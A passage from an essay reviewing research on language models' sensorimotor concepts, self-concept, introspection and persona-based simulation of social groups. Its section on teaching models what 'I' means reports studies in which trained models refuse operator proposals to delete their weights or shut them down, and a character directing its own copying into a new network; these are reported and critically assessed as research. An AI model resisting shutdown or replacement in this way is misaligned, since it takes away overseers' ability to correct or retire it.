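People's ratings of words are one way to provide such training. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* trained GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on ratings from the 11 Lancaster scales for senses and actions. The researchers trained it on 2,358 of 3,930 English words with Dutch translations, then tested it by having it rate the other 1,572.

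The researchers trained one version of the model on English ratings for all 11 scales, a second on Dutch ratings for the senses only, and a third on 800 of the multiple-choice questions written by Yang and colleagues, such as the one about elbows and hips. They then compared the overall pattern of each version's ratings with people's, using a score where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Training | Match on English words | Match on Dutch words |
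|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| English ratings | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.58 | 0.72 |

What the model learned from Dutch ratings therefore carried over to English, and vice versa. Training on sensory ratings also helped with movement. The version trained on Dutch ratings, which don't cover actions, rose from 0.11 to 0.35 on the action scales.

Training on the questions helped much less, and on 5 of the 11 scales it made the model's ratings no better than the original's. For touch, it raised the correlation with people's ratings from 0.32 to 0.53, while training on English ratings raised it to 0.83. Even training on ratings raised the correlation less for taste (from 0.36 to 0.56), perhaps because people give most words a taste rating near zero, which leaves little to learn from.

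These gains count against the idea that the original model did badly because it had no body. A high hearing score for "shouter" doesn't let a model hear anything, yet after training on about 26,000 such ratings, the model was much better at rating words for which it had received none. It must have used information it already had about those words, while the training taught it how people turn such information into a score. A lack of pictures is also unlikely to explain the original model's poor ratings. GPT-4o mini can process images, but its worst scale was sight, where its ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's.

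An enactivist could reply that the numbers came from people with bodies, so the model has only gained more second-hand contact with the world. That is true, but it implies that such contact can reach a model as symbols. A stronger reply is that the model learned to do a rating task, not to organise its concepts differently. The researchers write of reorganised "representations", but they measured the model's ratings, not its internal activity. The weak transfer from questions to ratings also suggests that what a model learns from one task may not carry over to another. The evidence for reorganised concepts would be more convincing if a model trained on ratings also became better at describing a marsh when nobody mentioned smells or sounds.

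### Adding pictures to the same model

When Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, they couldn't separate the effect of images from other differences between the models. Qin and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing seven text-only models with versions that developers had trained further on images and text.

Both versions in each pair answered yes-or-no questions about written descriptions of scenes. A description might mention a dog on a surfboard, and the question might be whether the scene contains any mammals. To get credit, a model also had to answer four variants of the question correctly, each replacing "mammals" with another category, such as "fruits". In six of the seven pairs, the version trained on images did better, even though the test included no pictures.

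Training on images seems to have helped the models apply what they had already learned from text, rather than teaching them more about which things are mammals. When the researchers asked directly whether one thing is a kind of another, the versions with and without image training did about equally well in most pairs. The arrangement of concepts inside the two versions was also nearly the same, with correlations of at least 0.95. The versions differed when they had to use this knowledge to answer a question. In the pair that the researchers examined most closely, questions about a true category were easier to separate from questions about a false one using the internal activity of the version trained on images.

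The researchers also found that this version did better on categories whose members look alike. Pictures may therefore help more with "equine", since horses and zebras resemble each other, than with "vertebrate", which includes animals as different in appearance as fish and frogs. If this is right, pictures may help even less with a food web, since a heron doesn't look like the frog it eats.

The evidence has weaknesses. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the internal differences *cause* the better answers. Also, two of the seven pairs were Llama models, whose text parameters Meta says it left unchanged when it added vision. Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. FLAVA gained about 8 percentage points on language tasks from training on images, while Molmo did worse than its text-only original on a general knowledge test.

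### Robots that model their own shape

Pictures still come from somebody else's viewpoint, whereas a robot's sensors move with the robot. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that learned how its own parts fitted together. It made small movements, compared its sensor readings with those that various possible bodies would have produced, and used the best match to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model of itself and found another way to move.

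In 2022, Boyuan Chen, Lipson and colleagues surrounded a robot arm with cameras and had the arm move at random. A neural network learned from the images to predict which parts of the surrounding space the arm would fill in any position. The predictions were accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace, and the arm could use them to reach a target without hitting an obstacle.

Unlike a text-only model, these robots have a description of one particular body that guides what that body does next. This resembles what Perry gained in the supermarket when he realised that the torn sack was his own. The robots have a small part of what people mean by a self, but neither could use the word or conclude anything from the sentence "I slept all afternoon".

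### A language model that receives a robot's sensor readings

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, tried to combine a robot's senses with a model's language. They sent Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash camera images, speed, distances to obstacles and other readings from a wheeled robot while the robot explored a room for three and a half minutes. They avoided technical words such as "sensors" so as not to give the answer away. Each time Gemini received new readings, it also received its previous answers and had to estimate what it was, how big it was, how it moved and what was around it.

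Gemini first described itself as a "static sensing unit". A later answer included "Mobile indoor robot designed for autonomous navigation". Another language model scored Gemini's answers from 0 to 5. Its answers about what it was averaged 3.27, with a 5 requiring the exact make of robot. It was less accurate about size, estimating the robot's length at 24 centimetres when it was 54.

Without camera images, Gemini's average score for identifying what it was fell to 1.66, and it often described itself as a hovering drone. Without its previous answers, its scores swung between 0 and 5. The researchers conclude that the system developed self-recognition, which they regard as a necessary step towards a minimal self.

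The measurements support only the narrower conclusion that Gemini identified the kind of machine the readings came from. A person given the same images and numbers could do this too, without believing they were a robot. The questions also gave some help, since asking how something moves suggests that it moves.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt that Gemini's concept of self changed. Their statistical analysis suggested that Gemini's judgement of how it moved depended on its idea of what it was, rather than the other way round. They explain that Gemini, unlike an infant, already knew a great deal about the world. It had learned about wheeled robots before the experiment, and it used the readings to choose which description to apply. The experiment did not retrain the network, so only its data about one machine changed.

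The experiment also gave Gemini no control over the robot's movement, which seems to be the part of having a body that the minimal self needs most. Separate navigation software drove the robot, so Gemini had no intention to compare with the result. The researchers define the minimal self by the senses of ownership and agency, but they measured neither. A more informative experiment would let the model steer, then secretly replace its camera images with those from a second robot. A system that could distinguish its own movements from another machine's should notice that turning left no longer changed what it saw.

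## Experiments on models' concept of self

A robot that models its own shape has one body that "I" can refer to. A language model's "I" could refer to several things, and some can outlast others. If a company deletes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and replaces them with a newer version, the line of models continues. Whether the model has ended depends on whether its "I" referred to the old weights or to the line of models.

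In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues describe six things that "I" could mean for a model: the weights, a single running instance, the character the model plays, the model together with the tools and memory around it, the line of successive versions, or all the copies running at once. They argue that which of these a model takes itself to be can change its behaviour as much as a change of goals.

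Douglas and colleagues gave models different identities in the instructions that precede a conversation. They measured how each identity affected a model's conduct in a test of misbehaviour, and had models rate, on a five-point scale, how much they would like to switch to another identity. The models gave their lowest ratings to a version of the weights identity, in which a model is identified with its weights, that contained planted contradictions. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) note that Douglas and colleagues also showed that a character trained into one network could direct its own copying into a fresh one.

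The low ratings suggest that models evaluate whether a description of them makes sense. But they also tend to favour whichever identity they already have. In later runs of the test, models that started with a contradictory identity usually gave it their highest average rating. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 preferred it every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 often identified the contradictions and sometimes explained them away. An identity supplied in the instructions may therefore be a role that a model keeps only while those instructions are in place.

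### Teaching a model what "I" means

Hao and Ho trained five openly available models on five meanings of "I", making a separate version of each model for each meaning. For every meaning they used 1,200 short dialogues, each with a question about identity and an answer. In the dialogues that define "I" as the model's weights, the model is a specific set of numbers, anything running on the same numbers is also the model, and the model ends when no copy of them exists. The dialogues contained only statements of this kind, and Hao and Ho used another model to check that none expressed or implied a wish, an intention, a value judgement or a claim about consciousness.

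The researchers then gave the models written scenarios. In one, the model checks records for a service, and an operator proposes replacing its weights and deleting every copy of the old ones. The new weights would do the job equally well, and the model's goal, preferences and memories would stay the same. The model must approve or decline the proposal. In other scenarios, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences would end.

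The table gives Hao and Ho's figures for the rise in refusals when a proposal would end what a model had learned to call "I". The last column gives the models' answers to a separate question, whether an identical copy running elsewhere is the model itself. Before training, the models said yes less than 1% of the time.

| What "I" means | What ends it | Reported rise in refusals (percentage points) | Says an identical copy is itself |
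|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: the exact trained numbers | No copy of the numbers is left | 45 | 70% |
| Instance: this running process | The process stops | 52 | 0% |
| Family: the whole line of versions | No version is left | 27 | 39% |
| Goal: whatever the model is working towards | No system pursues that goal | 8 | 80% |
| Preferences: whatever stable preferences it has | Nothing has those preferences | 24 | 83% |

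Hao and Ho describe these rises as changes from the original models, but their model-by-model results don't match this. The original models refused to have their preferences replaced 97% of the time on average, so a rise of 24 points was impossible. After training on preferences, they refused 91% of the time. The reported figures look more like comparisons with versions trained on the other four meanings of "I", which refused to give up their preferences 67% of the time on average, 24 points below 91%. Compared with the original models, refusals rose from 53% to 71% for weights but stayed at 69% for goals.

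The comparison between trained versions is still informative, and in one way better, because all the versions had the same amount of practice at describing what they were. Differences between them should therefore come from what they had learned to call "I". The result for gpt-oss-120b is especially relevant because OpenAI trained it on text alone. The version trained to call its weights "I" refused to give them up in 61% of the cases where it made a decision, compared with an average of 18% for the other four versions.

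In another scenario, an operator proposes to shut the model down, delete its weights and hand its work to another system. Versions trained on weights approved 74% of the time when the other system was an identical copy, but only 18% of the time when it was an unrelated model. Their answers evidently depended on whether the same weights would still exist somewhere. This counts against the explanation that training merely made certain words more important, so that a version trained on weights would defend anything described as "parameters". Versions trained on the running instance approved only 11% and 5% of the time, respectively, as would be expected if they were responding to the fact that their process would stop in either case.

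These choices are better evidence than the answers to the question about the copy. The models had already been taught that anything with the same weights, goal or preferences was the model, so those that answered yes were mostly repeating their training. (The 39% for family is low partly because many answers described the two systems as members of one line, and the researchers counted those as a no.) The dialogues did not cover which proposals to approve, so to choose, a model had to combine the new meaning of "I" with what it already knew about how anyone responds to a threat to themselves.

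In that sense, text alone can give a model a working concept of self. The concept supports new inferences, and it connects a description to a decision, much as Perry's realisation that the torn sack was *his* made him stop. It is also oddly easy to replace, whereas few people would come to believe that they were their family tree after studying 1,200 flashcards. The same network could learn any of the five meanings, so it can't have discovered what it really was.

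Choices in written scenarios are weak evidence of what a model would do. The models had no tools and no access to their own weights, so they could not protect anything. Training text also contains many stories about characters, including machines, that resist being destroyed. A model may be choosing the answer such a character would give, without any tendency to act on it in other work.

The results behind the averages also differ widely. When an operator proposed making an extra copy of the model, with no practical benefit, approval rose from 15% to between 42% and 53% for the four meanings that allow more than one self. But for Google's Gemma 4, approval fell from 69% before training to 12% or less for each of those four. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

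The self-concept the researchers installed is closest to a narrative self, though a thin one, since it describes what the model is and when it would end but includes no past. They suggest that the "instance" version corresponds to the minimal self. However, a model that has learned to call itself a running process has only learned a *description* of the subject of an experience, just as the others learned to call themselves a goal or a family.

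### Recognising which messages are one's own

A description of itself is not much use to a system that can't tell which words in a conversation are its own. Lewis's two gods lacked this kind of knowledge even though they knew every fact. Li and colleagues divide the ability to recognise one's own words into two parts. A self-index is a difference in a model's internal activity that marks a message as the model's own, and self-reference is the ability to use that mark to recognise the message. They compare a self-index to a singing cricket dampening its response to its own chirps, and self-reference to a chimpanzee recognising itself in a mirror, which far fewer animals can do.

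The researchers wrote 150 neutral descriptions and put each one in turn under the labels that chat software gives to messages from the assistant, the user and the system (whoever wrote the standing instructions). Since the text was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the label.

They then measured how far apart the three versions were inside the network. Suppose that the user and system versions are at a distance of 1 from each other, and that the assistant version is at a distance of 4 from both. (These numbers are invented.) For each version, divide the distance between the other two by that version's average distance from them:

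assistant: 1 / ((4 + 4) / 2) = 0.25

user: 4 / ((4 + 1) / 2) = 1.6

system: 4 / ((4 + 1) / 2) = 1.6

The version with the lowest score stands apart from the other two. Li and colleagues counted a layer of the network as carrying a self-index if the assistant version had the lowest score for at least 80% of the texts set aside for testing. By this measure, 13 of the 25 models had a self-index.

Next, they asked each model who had written the message. Seven models answered "you", meaning the assistant, more often for messages under the assistant's label than for the same text under the other labels. All seven had a self-index. If the two abilities were unrelated, the chance of this can be found by counting the ways of choosing seven models from the 13 with an index and from all 25:

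1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

So a model apparently needs the mark to recognise its own messages, but six models had the mark and didn't use it to do so. "Recognise" overstates what some of the other seven did, because the researchers required a difference of only 10 percentage points. In later tests, gpt-oss-120b claimed 99% of the messages under its own label and none of the user's. EXAONE 4.0.1, from the South Korean company LG, claimed 24% and 5% respectively.

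To test whether the models used the mark, the researchers edited it in six of them. In each layer, they took the eight activity patterns that best distinguished the model's own messages from the user's, and replaced their values with those from the user's version of the same text. The models then answered "you" at most 7% of the time. The opposite edit led models to say they had written messages that carried the user's label. It closed more than half the gap between the two labels in every model except one, where it closed 9%. With either edit, the models could still multiply two numbers and report the last number in the message, so the edits hadn't simply damaged them.

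The effect also appeared in a game in which the model wasn't asked who had written anything. One player thinks of a secret number and the other guesses it. One of them writes that they will choose the number. If that message has the assistant's label, the model should tell the other player to guess, and if it has the user's label, the model should guess. Under one version of the rules, removing the mark made gpt-oss-120b take the wrong role in every game. Adding the mark to the user's message raised by 72 percentage points the share of games in which gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model, acted as the player with the secret. Some edits had no effect in some models, but none shifted the roles in the opposite direction.

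The main limit of the study is that the mark follows the label. The researchers, not the models, wrote all the texts, and models claimed them anyway. They were like a child who finds her coat by the name tag and will happily go home in someone else's if the tags have been switched. In one model, even the label wasn't enough. The software puts an empty space for reasoning into the assistant's messages, and when the researchers took this out, Qwen3.8-27B's rate of claiming its own messages fell from 79% to 10%. (It fell less, to 63%, when the model reasoned in writing before it answered.)

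Two of the seven models that recognised their messages are gpt-oss models, which are trained only on text, so this ability doesn't require pictures. Two earlier Qwen models have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index, so training must make the difference. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is practice as an agent, where a model does badly if it confuses its own records with a web page or a user's request. If they are right, this part of the concept comes from acting and receiving feedback, not from reading alone. They haven't yet tested this by comparing the same model before and after such practice.

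### Detecting a thought that somebody else inserted

Anyone reading a conversation can use the labels in it, whereas introspection should give a model information about itself that an outsider with the same text would lack. This is hard to establish. Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's internal activity and found that the model could learn from examples to predict the labels. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel repeated the test in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) with simple classifiers given only the sentences. The classifiers did as well as the model, so the model may have been relying on the sentences and not on its own states.

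Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing a model's internal activity without changing the text. He found patterns for words such as "bread" much as Sofroniew and colleagues had for emotions. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, added one of the patterns to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

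At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, they never reported one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. Injecting the same patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

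The ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers seemed to reflect the injected concept. He also warns that models embellish. Opus 4.1 correctly connected one injected pattern with shouting, but it also called the pattern "overly intense", which the experiment could not confirm.

Singh and colleagues argue that a model could pass this test just by noticing that something is odd, without knowing whether an injection or the prompt caused it. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, two openly available models that had produced results like Claude's on the original test, often reported these new trials as injections too. Even when the researchers offered "a manipulated prompt" as a possible answer, the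 models couldn't reliably distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models, which might have done better.

A simple alarm could also pass this harder test if it were set to print "my activations were altered" whenever the activity passed a certain level. Singh and colleagues would therefore want further evidence that the model has an internal state *about* its other internal states, which Lindsey accepts he hasn't shown directly.

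Other researchers disagree about how much a model learns from an injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that the models they tested could detect that something had happened without identifying what. Their results depended heavily on the prompt, but some evidence of introspection remained after they controlled for this. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model. The model usually denied the injection, although its middle layers showed signs of detecting it. After the model was given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6 percentage points.

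After the model had read the document, its guesses also carried 1.05 bits of information about which concept was involved. Identifying nine equally likely concepts perfectly would take log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, so the guesses carried about a third of the information needed. That is more than they would carry if the model could only detect that something was unusual, but far less than clear knowledge of its own thoughts would provide.

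*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how detection works inside Google's Gemma 3 27B. Some features respond to a disturbance and suppress others that make the model answer "No". Naming the concept relies mostly on separate processes in later layers. This fits the idea that detection is largely a general signal that something is wrong, but the mechanism is more complicated than a bias towards saying yes.

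The study also tested when the ability appears during training. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Experiments with another model, OLMo, suggest that the important step is learning from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. Imitating good answers wasn't enough. The topic of the pairs hardly mattered, so the models probably didn't acquire the ability by reading about introspection. The pairs were still text, so these results aren't evidence that the ability needs a body.

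Assistant training also seems to hide part of the ability, so a model's denial that it notices anything is poor evidence that it doesn't. Removing the pattern that leads Gemma to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

### Whether the model meant to say it

One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing the minimal self because it concerns who produced an action. He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then wrote in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident.

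He then repeated the test but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced answer. This made Opus 4.1 more likely to accept the word as intended, and it gave a made-up reason for having thought of bread. Injecting a different concept, or injecting "bread" after the answer, had much less effect. The model apparently checked the word against what it had been about to output.

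The model couldn't have used the assistant's label, the mark that Li and colleagues studied, to decide whether "bread" was its own word, because the word appeared under that label in every case. Frith thinks people make a similar comparison when they recognise thoughts as their own. The reasons the model invented resemble those given by Gazzaniga's split-brain patients.

Whether this is part of a minimal self depends on the definition. If Tani's robot has a minimal self, then Opus 4.1 has a small and unreliable part of one. But if a minimal self has to be conscious, as Strawson thinks, none of these experiments tests for it. Even the functional comparison with people is incomplete. A person usually feels that a movement is theirs while making it, whereas Opus 4.1 judged a single word, and only afterwards, when asked. It also had no movement or change in its surroundings to compare with what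 it had intended.

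## How models portray social groups

Researchers can tell a language model to answer as a member of a group, such as women living in America, and it will reply in the first person. This is called persona prompting. Some researchers and several companies use the answers in place of surveys because recruiting people costs far more. Persona prompting also tests a model's concept of community in a way that factual questions can't. Members and outsiders may agree on every fact about a group and still describe it differently, so researchers can check whose descriptions the model's answers resemble.

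### Whose answers the models resemble

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, chose 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability. They paid 3,200 people to answer questions. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. They also collected 100 answers for each identity from each of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models.

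One question was about what it is like to have a given identity in American society today. Others were about views on political topics that tend to divide the groups, such as immigration or healthcare. People of different races also judged whether messages were offensive, and people of different genders rewrote complaints more positively.

The researchers compared the answers using six measures, some based on shared words, some on meaning and some on a five-point scale. Testing four models gave 24 comparisons for the question about having the identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders in 23 of these comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The two political questions gave 48 comparisons. The models' answers were closer to those of outsiders in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired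 vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The effect did not appear when the models judged messages or rewrote complaints. Wang and colleagues call the tendency to sound like an outsider "misportrayal".

These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because all six measures describe the same answers. In many cases, the human members and outsiders didn't differ significantly from each other, so the models' answers being closer to the outsiders' may not mean much. Members and outsiders differed more clearly for Black people and Black women, who weren't among the groups that the models misportrayed most consistently.

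### A blind persona on immigration

When GPT-4 answered the immigration question as a person with impaired vision, it wrote of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border" and added that its views came more from sounds, words and feelings that others had described. But blind people can follow the news and form opinions about visas or border security as other people do. The answer reads like a sighted person's attempt to imagine someone about whom they know only that the person is blind.

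A simplified example shows how a measure based on shared words would pick this up. Suppose that each answer comes down to four main words (apart from the model's, these are invented):

| Who is answering | Main words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as a blind person | border, see, images, crowds |
| A blind person | border, visas, jobs, family |
| A sighted person imitating one | border, see, images, sounds |

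The distance between two answers is 1 minus the number of words they share, divided by the number of different words in both together.

GPT-4 to the blind person: 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86

GPT-4 to the sighted imitator: 1 − 3/5 = 0.40

For each of a model's 100 answers, the researchers found the closest answer from a group member and the closest from an outsider, then tested whether the two average distances differed.

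The outsiders in this study had bodies, families and neighbours. If they describe blindness in the same mistaken way as a model, then lacking a body isn't necessary for making that mistake. Like the model, though, they don't belong to the group they are describing.

### Why text that names a group is often by outsiders

Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to the fact that writers seldom state their identity. A model therefore can't easily learn which texts blind people wrote, only which texts mention blindness, and sighted people wrote many of those. Suppose that blind people write 1,000 posts about immigration and mention their blindness in 2% of them, while sighted people write 100,000 and mention a blind person in 0.1%. (Again, the numbers are invented.)

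posts by blind people that mention blindness: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20

posts by sighted people that mention blindness: 100,000 × 0.001 = 100

Blind writers are 20 times as likely as sighted writers to mention blindness, yet sighted people wrote five-sixths of the posts that mention it. Only 20 of the 1,000 posts by blind people do. The other 980 are also in the training text, but nothing connects them with blindness. This is another form of reporting bias, like the overrepresentation of black sheep in print. The 20 posts are probably unusual too, since their writers presumably mentioned being blind because it mattered to what they were saying. A model that learned only from those 20 would still overestimate how often blindness affects a blind person's opinions.

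The same explanation fits the surprising result for White people. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race because they treat it as the norm, so other people write much of the text that mentions White people's race.

If this explanation is right, a cue that often accompanies members' own writing, such as an author's name, should work better than the name of the group. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often moved the answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. Names helped less for White men and women, and they can't help with blindness, which a name doesn't reveal.

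### Knowing the majority view but not the spread

All four models also gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure, a fault that Wang and colleagues call flattening. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the scale. Their non-binary personas often complained that people ignored their pronouns, while the human participants described more complicated situations; one participant, for example, used both "he" and "they". Making GPT-4's output more random didn't solve the problem, because the answers turned into nonsense before their meanings became as varied as people's.

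Wang and colleagues blame flattening on the training objective, which they say rewards a model for producing the most likely text. That part of their argument is weaker, because the standard penalty for predicting the next word is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real proportions. If 60 of 100 members support a policy and 40 oppose it, a model that gives "support" a probability of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.97 bits, compared with 2.67 bits for a model that gives it 0.99. Prediction alone should therefore discourage flattening.

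Training as an assistant is a more likely cause, since it rewards the kind of answer that people prefer. The results in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) would fit this explanation. The study had assistant models answer survey questions as members of American demographic groups. In 88% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B gave one answer a probability above 0.999, a level of agreement that real groups almost never approach. It was good at picking the majority's answer, so it had apparently learned what most members think, but its answers didn't reflect how much they disagree. The study didn't test the same model before its assistant training, which would settle the question.

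### The same model with a different prompt

Lutz and colleagues also varied the wording of the persona prompt, using five open models and 15 combinations of race and gender. Some prompts named the group ("a Hispanic woman") and others used a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). The researchers either told the model who it was, told it to think of such a person, or presented the details as an interview. The models then described themselves in the persona they were given. The descriptions for non-binary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were the most stereotyped and the least varied.

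Although all the prompts were in English, the models sometimes replied in another language when playing Hispanic personas. One model, OLMo 2 32B, did this 98.8% of the time when the prompt told it to think of a Hispanic person. It never did so when the prompt used a surname instead or presented the same information in an interview. Neither change gave the model any more experience of Hispanic life. It could already write a more ordinary self-description, and the wording of the prompt determined whether it did.

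Less stereotyped answers aren't always more accurate. Lutz and colleagues measured how far models' answers to 100 survey questions were from the real group's. A perfect match would score 0 and random answers 0.25. The best model scored 0.14 whether the prompt used surnames or group names, and 0.12 when a group name appeared in an interview. Two of the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse than random answers. Surnames may reduce stereotypes partly because models don't connect them with the group. Some surnames common among Black Americans led models to describe people living in France.

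Prompts may also affect a model's style more than its opinions. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing the entire demographic identity in a prompt changed a model's survey answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably towards the group's real views. Wang and colleagues found that in free-form answers, models exaggerated the differences between groups even more than human imitators did. GPT-4 began some answers as a Black woman with "Hey sis" and some as a White man with "Hey buddy". The two studies used different models and questions, but a single model could easily give much the same opinion in a different voice.

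In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and had them invent a person to fit each one. GPT-4o made 99% of these people white and only about 1 in 1,000 conservative. The researchers then changed the questionnaires to give the highest possible score for "psychoticism", a scale that, despite its name, has much to do with ignoring rules and conventions. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89%. GPT-4o evidently linked being unconventional with being non-binary so strongly that its output did not reflect how few people are non-binary.

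With GPT-3.5, the share stayed below 1%. Both models come from the same company and learned from large amounts of web text, so the stereotype can't come only from what people write. The choice of text or the later training must also matter.

### How much the remedies recover

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that models give biased and overly uniform answers, but argues that researchers can fix this. It cites a study in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the average effects found in 70 experiments on Americans, after an adjustment for measurement error. However, a model can predict averages well and still portray people as too similar to one another.

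Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans, gave a model each person's transcript, and had it answer a survey as that person. The model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks apart. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the model would match 68% (85% of 80%). Accuracy also varied less between demographic groups when the model was given transcripts than when prompts only named the groups.

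So giving the model a person's own words helped, although naming their group had not. However, someone who has talked about their life for two hours may have already answered some of the survey questions, so the result doesn't show that the model understood the person's community any better.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of examples, can restore much of the variety. In *Can Finetuning LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025) had 929 Americans play robbers in a game. A queen made a possibly false announcement about new security at two beaches where she kept treasure. The players estimated how likely each beach was to have the new security, then chose one to rob or stayed away. GPT-4.1 played the same game before and after fine-tuning on some of the players' answers.

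| | Original model | After about 30 people's answers | After about 230 people's answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different sets of beliefs | 19 | 244 to 374 | 308 to 338 | 340 |
| Robbed the beach they thought most likely to be protected | Nearly 100% | Less than half as often | About 24% | 25% |
| Statistically significant effects reproduced | 2 of 8 | 0 to 5 of 13 | 7 to 9 of 13 | 13 |

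(The original model never stayed away, so the researchers could check only some of the effects.)

Thirty people's answers were enough to remove most of the uniformity, and fine-tuning at least halved the gap between the model's beliefs and people's in every ethnic group. But varied answers aren't necessarily accurate. One model had more sets of beliefs than the real players and reproduced none of the effects. The best version, trained on about half as many people as the versions in the fourth column, reproduced 10 of the 13 effects but also produced false ones. The model still matched White players most closely, even when trained on roughly equal numbers of people from each ethnic group. Since the game had nothing to do with ethnicity, it tests flattening much better than misportrayal.

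Another remedy is to replace the single model with many. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes a system built by Dahiya's company, Semilattice, that sorts writers into clusters by how they write and trains a separate add-on to the same model for each cluster. Dahiya tested 400 of these add-ons on shopkeepers and other small merchants. If a merchant answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the system predicts 6, the prediction is off by one of six possible steps and scores 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. The typical cluster scored 0.775, compared with 0.717 for an earlier system that imitated individuals.

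It is hard to tell from that comparison how much of the gap the mixture closes, because the two systems answered different questions about different people. Dahiya also acknowledges that a flattened model can score well on this measure. If real answers were spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always chose the middle would score 0.70. Encouragingly, the weakest clusters weren't concentrated in any one demographic group, but he doesn't report whether the system sounds more like merchants or like people describing merchants.

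### Whether members' own text would be enough

If models misportray a group because outsiders wrote much of the text about it, training a model on text known to be by members should remove the error. If it did, the fault would lie in the sources, not in the lack of a body. If the error persisted, belonging to a group might teach members something they don't put in writing, such as what it is like to be party to a joint commitment.

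In the closest existing test, *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of making Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answer as ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They either named the group in the prompt or used versions of the model that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts by the group's members. They compared the answers to 193 questions with the answers people gave in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs.

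The versions trained on members' posts came closer to the real answers on individual questions. The researchers also checked which answers go together, such as whether groups that care more about family also show more respect for authority. On this test, naming the group in the prompt did slightly better than training on posts, but neither method matched people.

So members' text helped, but errors remained. It is too early to attribute these to a lack of membership, because the posts came from forums such as AskAGerman, where people question Germans *as Germans*. The replies probably overstate how much being German matters to what Germans think, just as the 20 posts that mention blindness probably overstate how much blindness matters. The test of which answers go together also relies on only ten groups, some of which overlap.

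Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, suggest a different reason why such errors might remain. They argue that models imitate the opinions people express without representing how people arrive at them. Suppose two neighbours oppose a new block of flats, one because of rising rents and the other because of parking. A promise of low rents might win over only the first, but a model that had learned only that both were opposed couldn't predict this. They answer the objection that any simulation has to generalise about groups by arguing that the problem is that models generalise without working out how age, race and class combine to shape what someone believes. The mismatch that Williams and colleagues found fits this argument, but it would also fit a shortage of suitable text.

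So far, the evidence suggests that models misportray social groups more because of their text sources and later training than because they lack a body. Using surnames, interviews or a few dozen people's answers reduced the errors without giving the model a body or a place in a community. No study has yet shown that misportrayal persists after training on plenty of ordinary writing by group members about subjects unrelated to their identity.

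Such a study should also include human outsiders who read some of the same writing. If members described the group differently from both the model and these readers, they would seem to have learned something by belonging that can't be learned from reading alone. If the readers' descriptions were closer to the members' than the model's were, the readers' own experience of living in a community might be helping them understand what they read.

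## How language-model agents behave in groups

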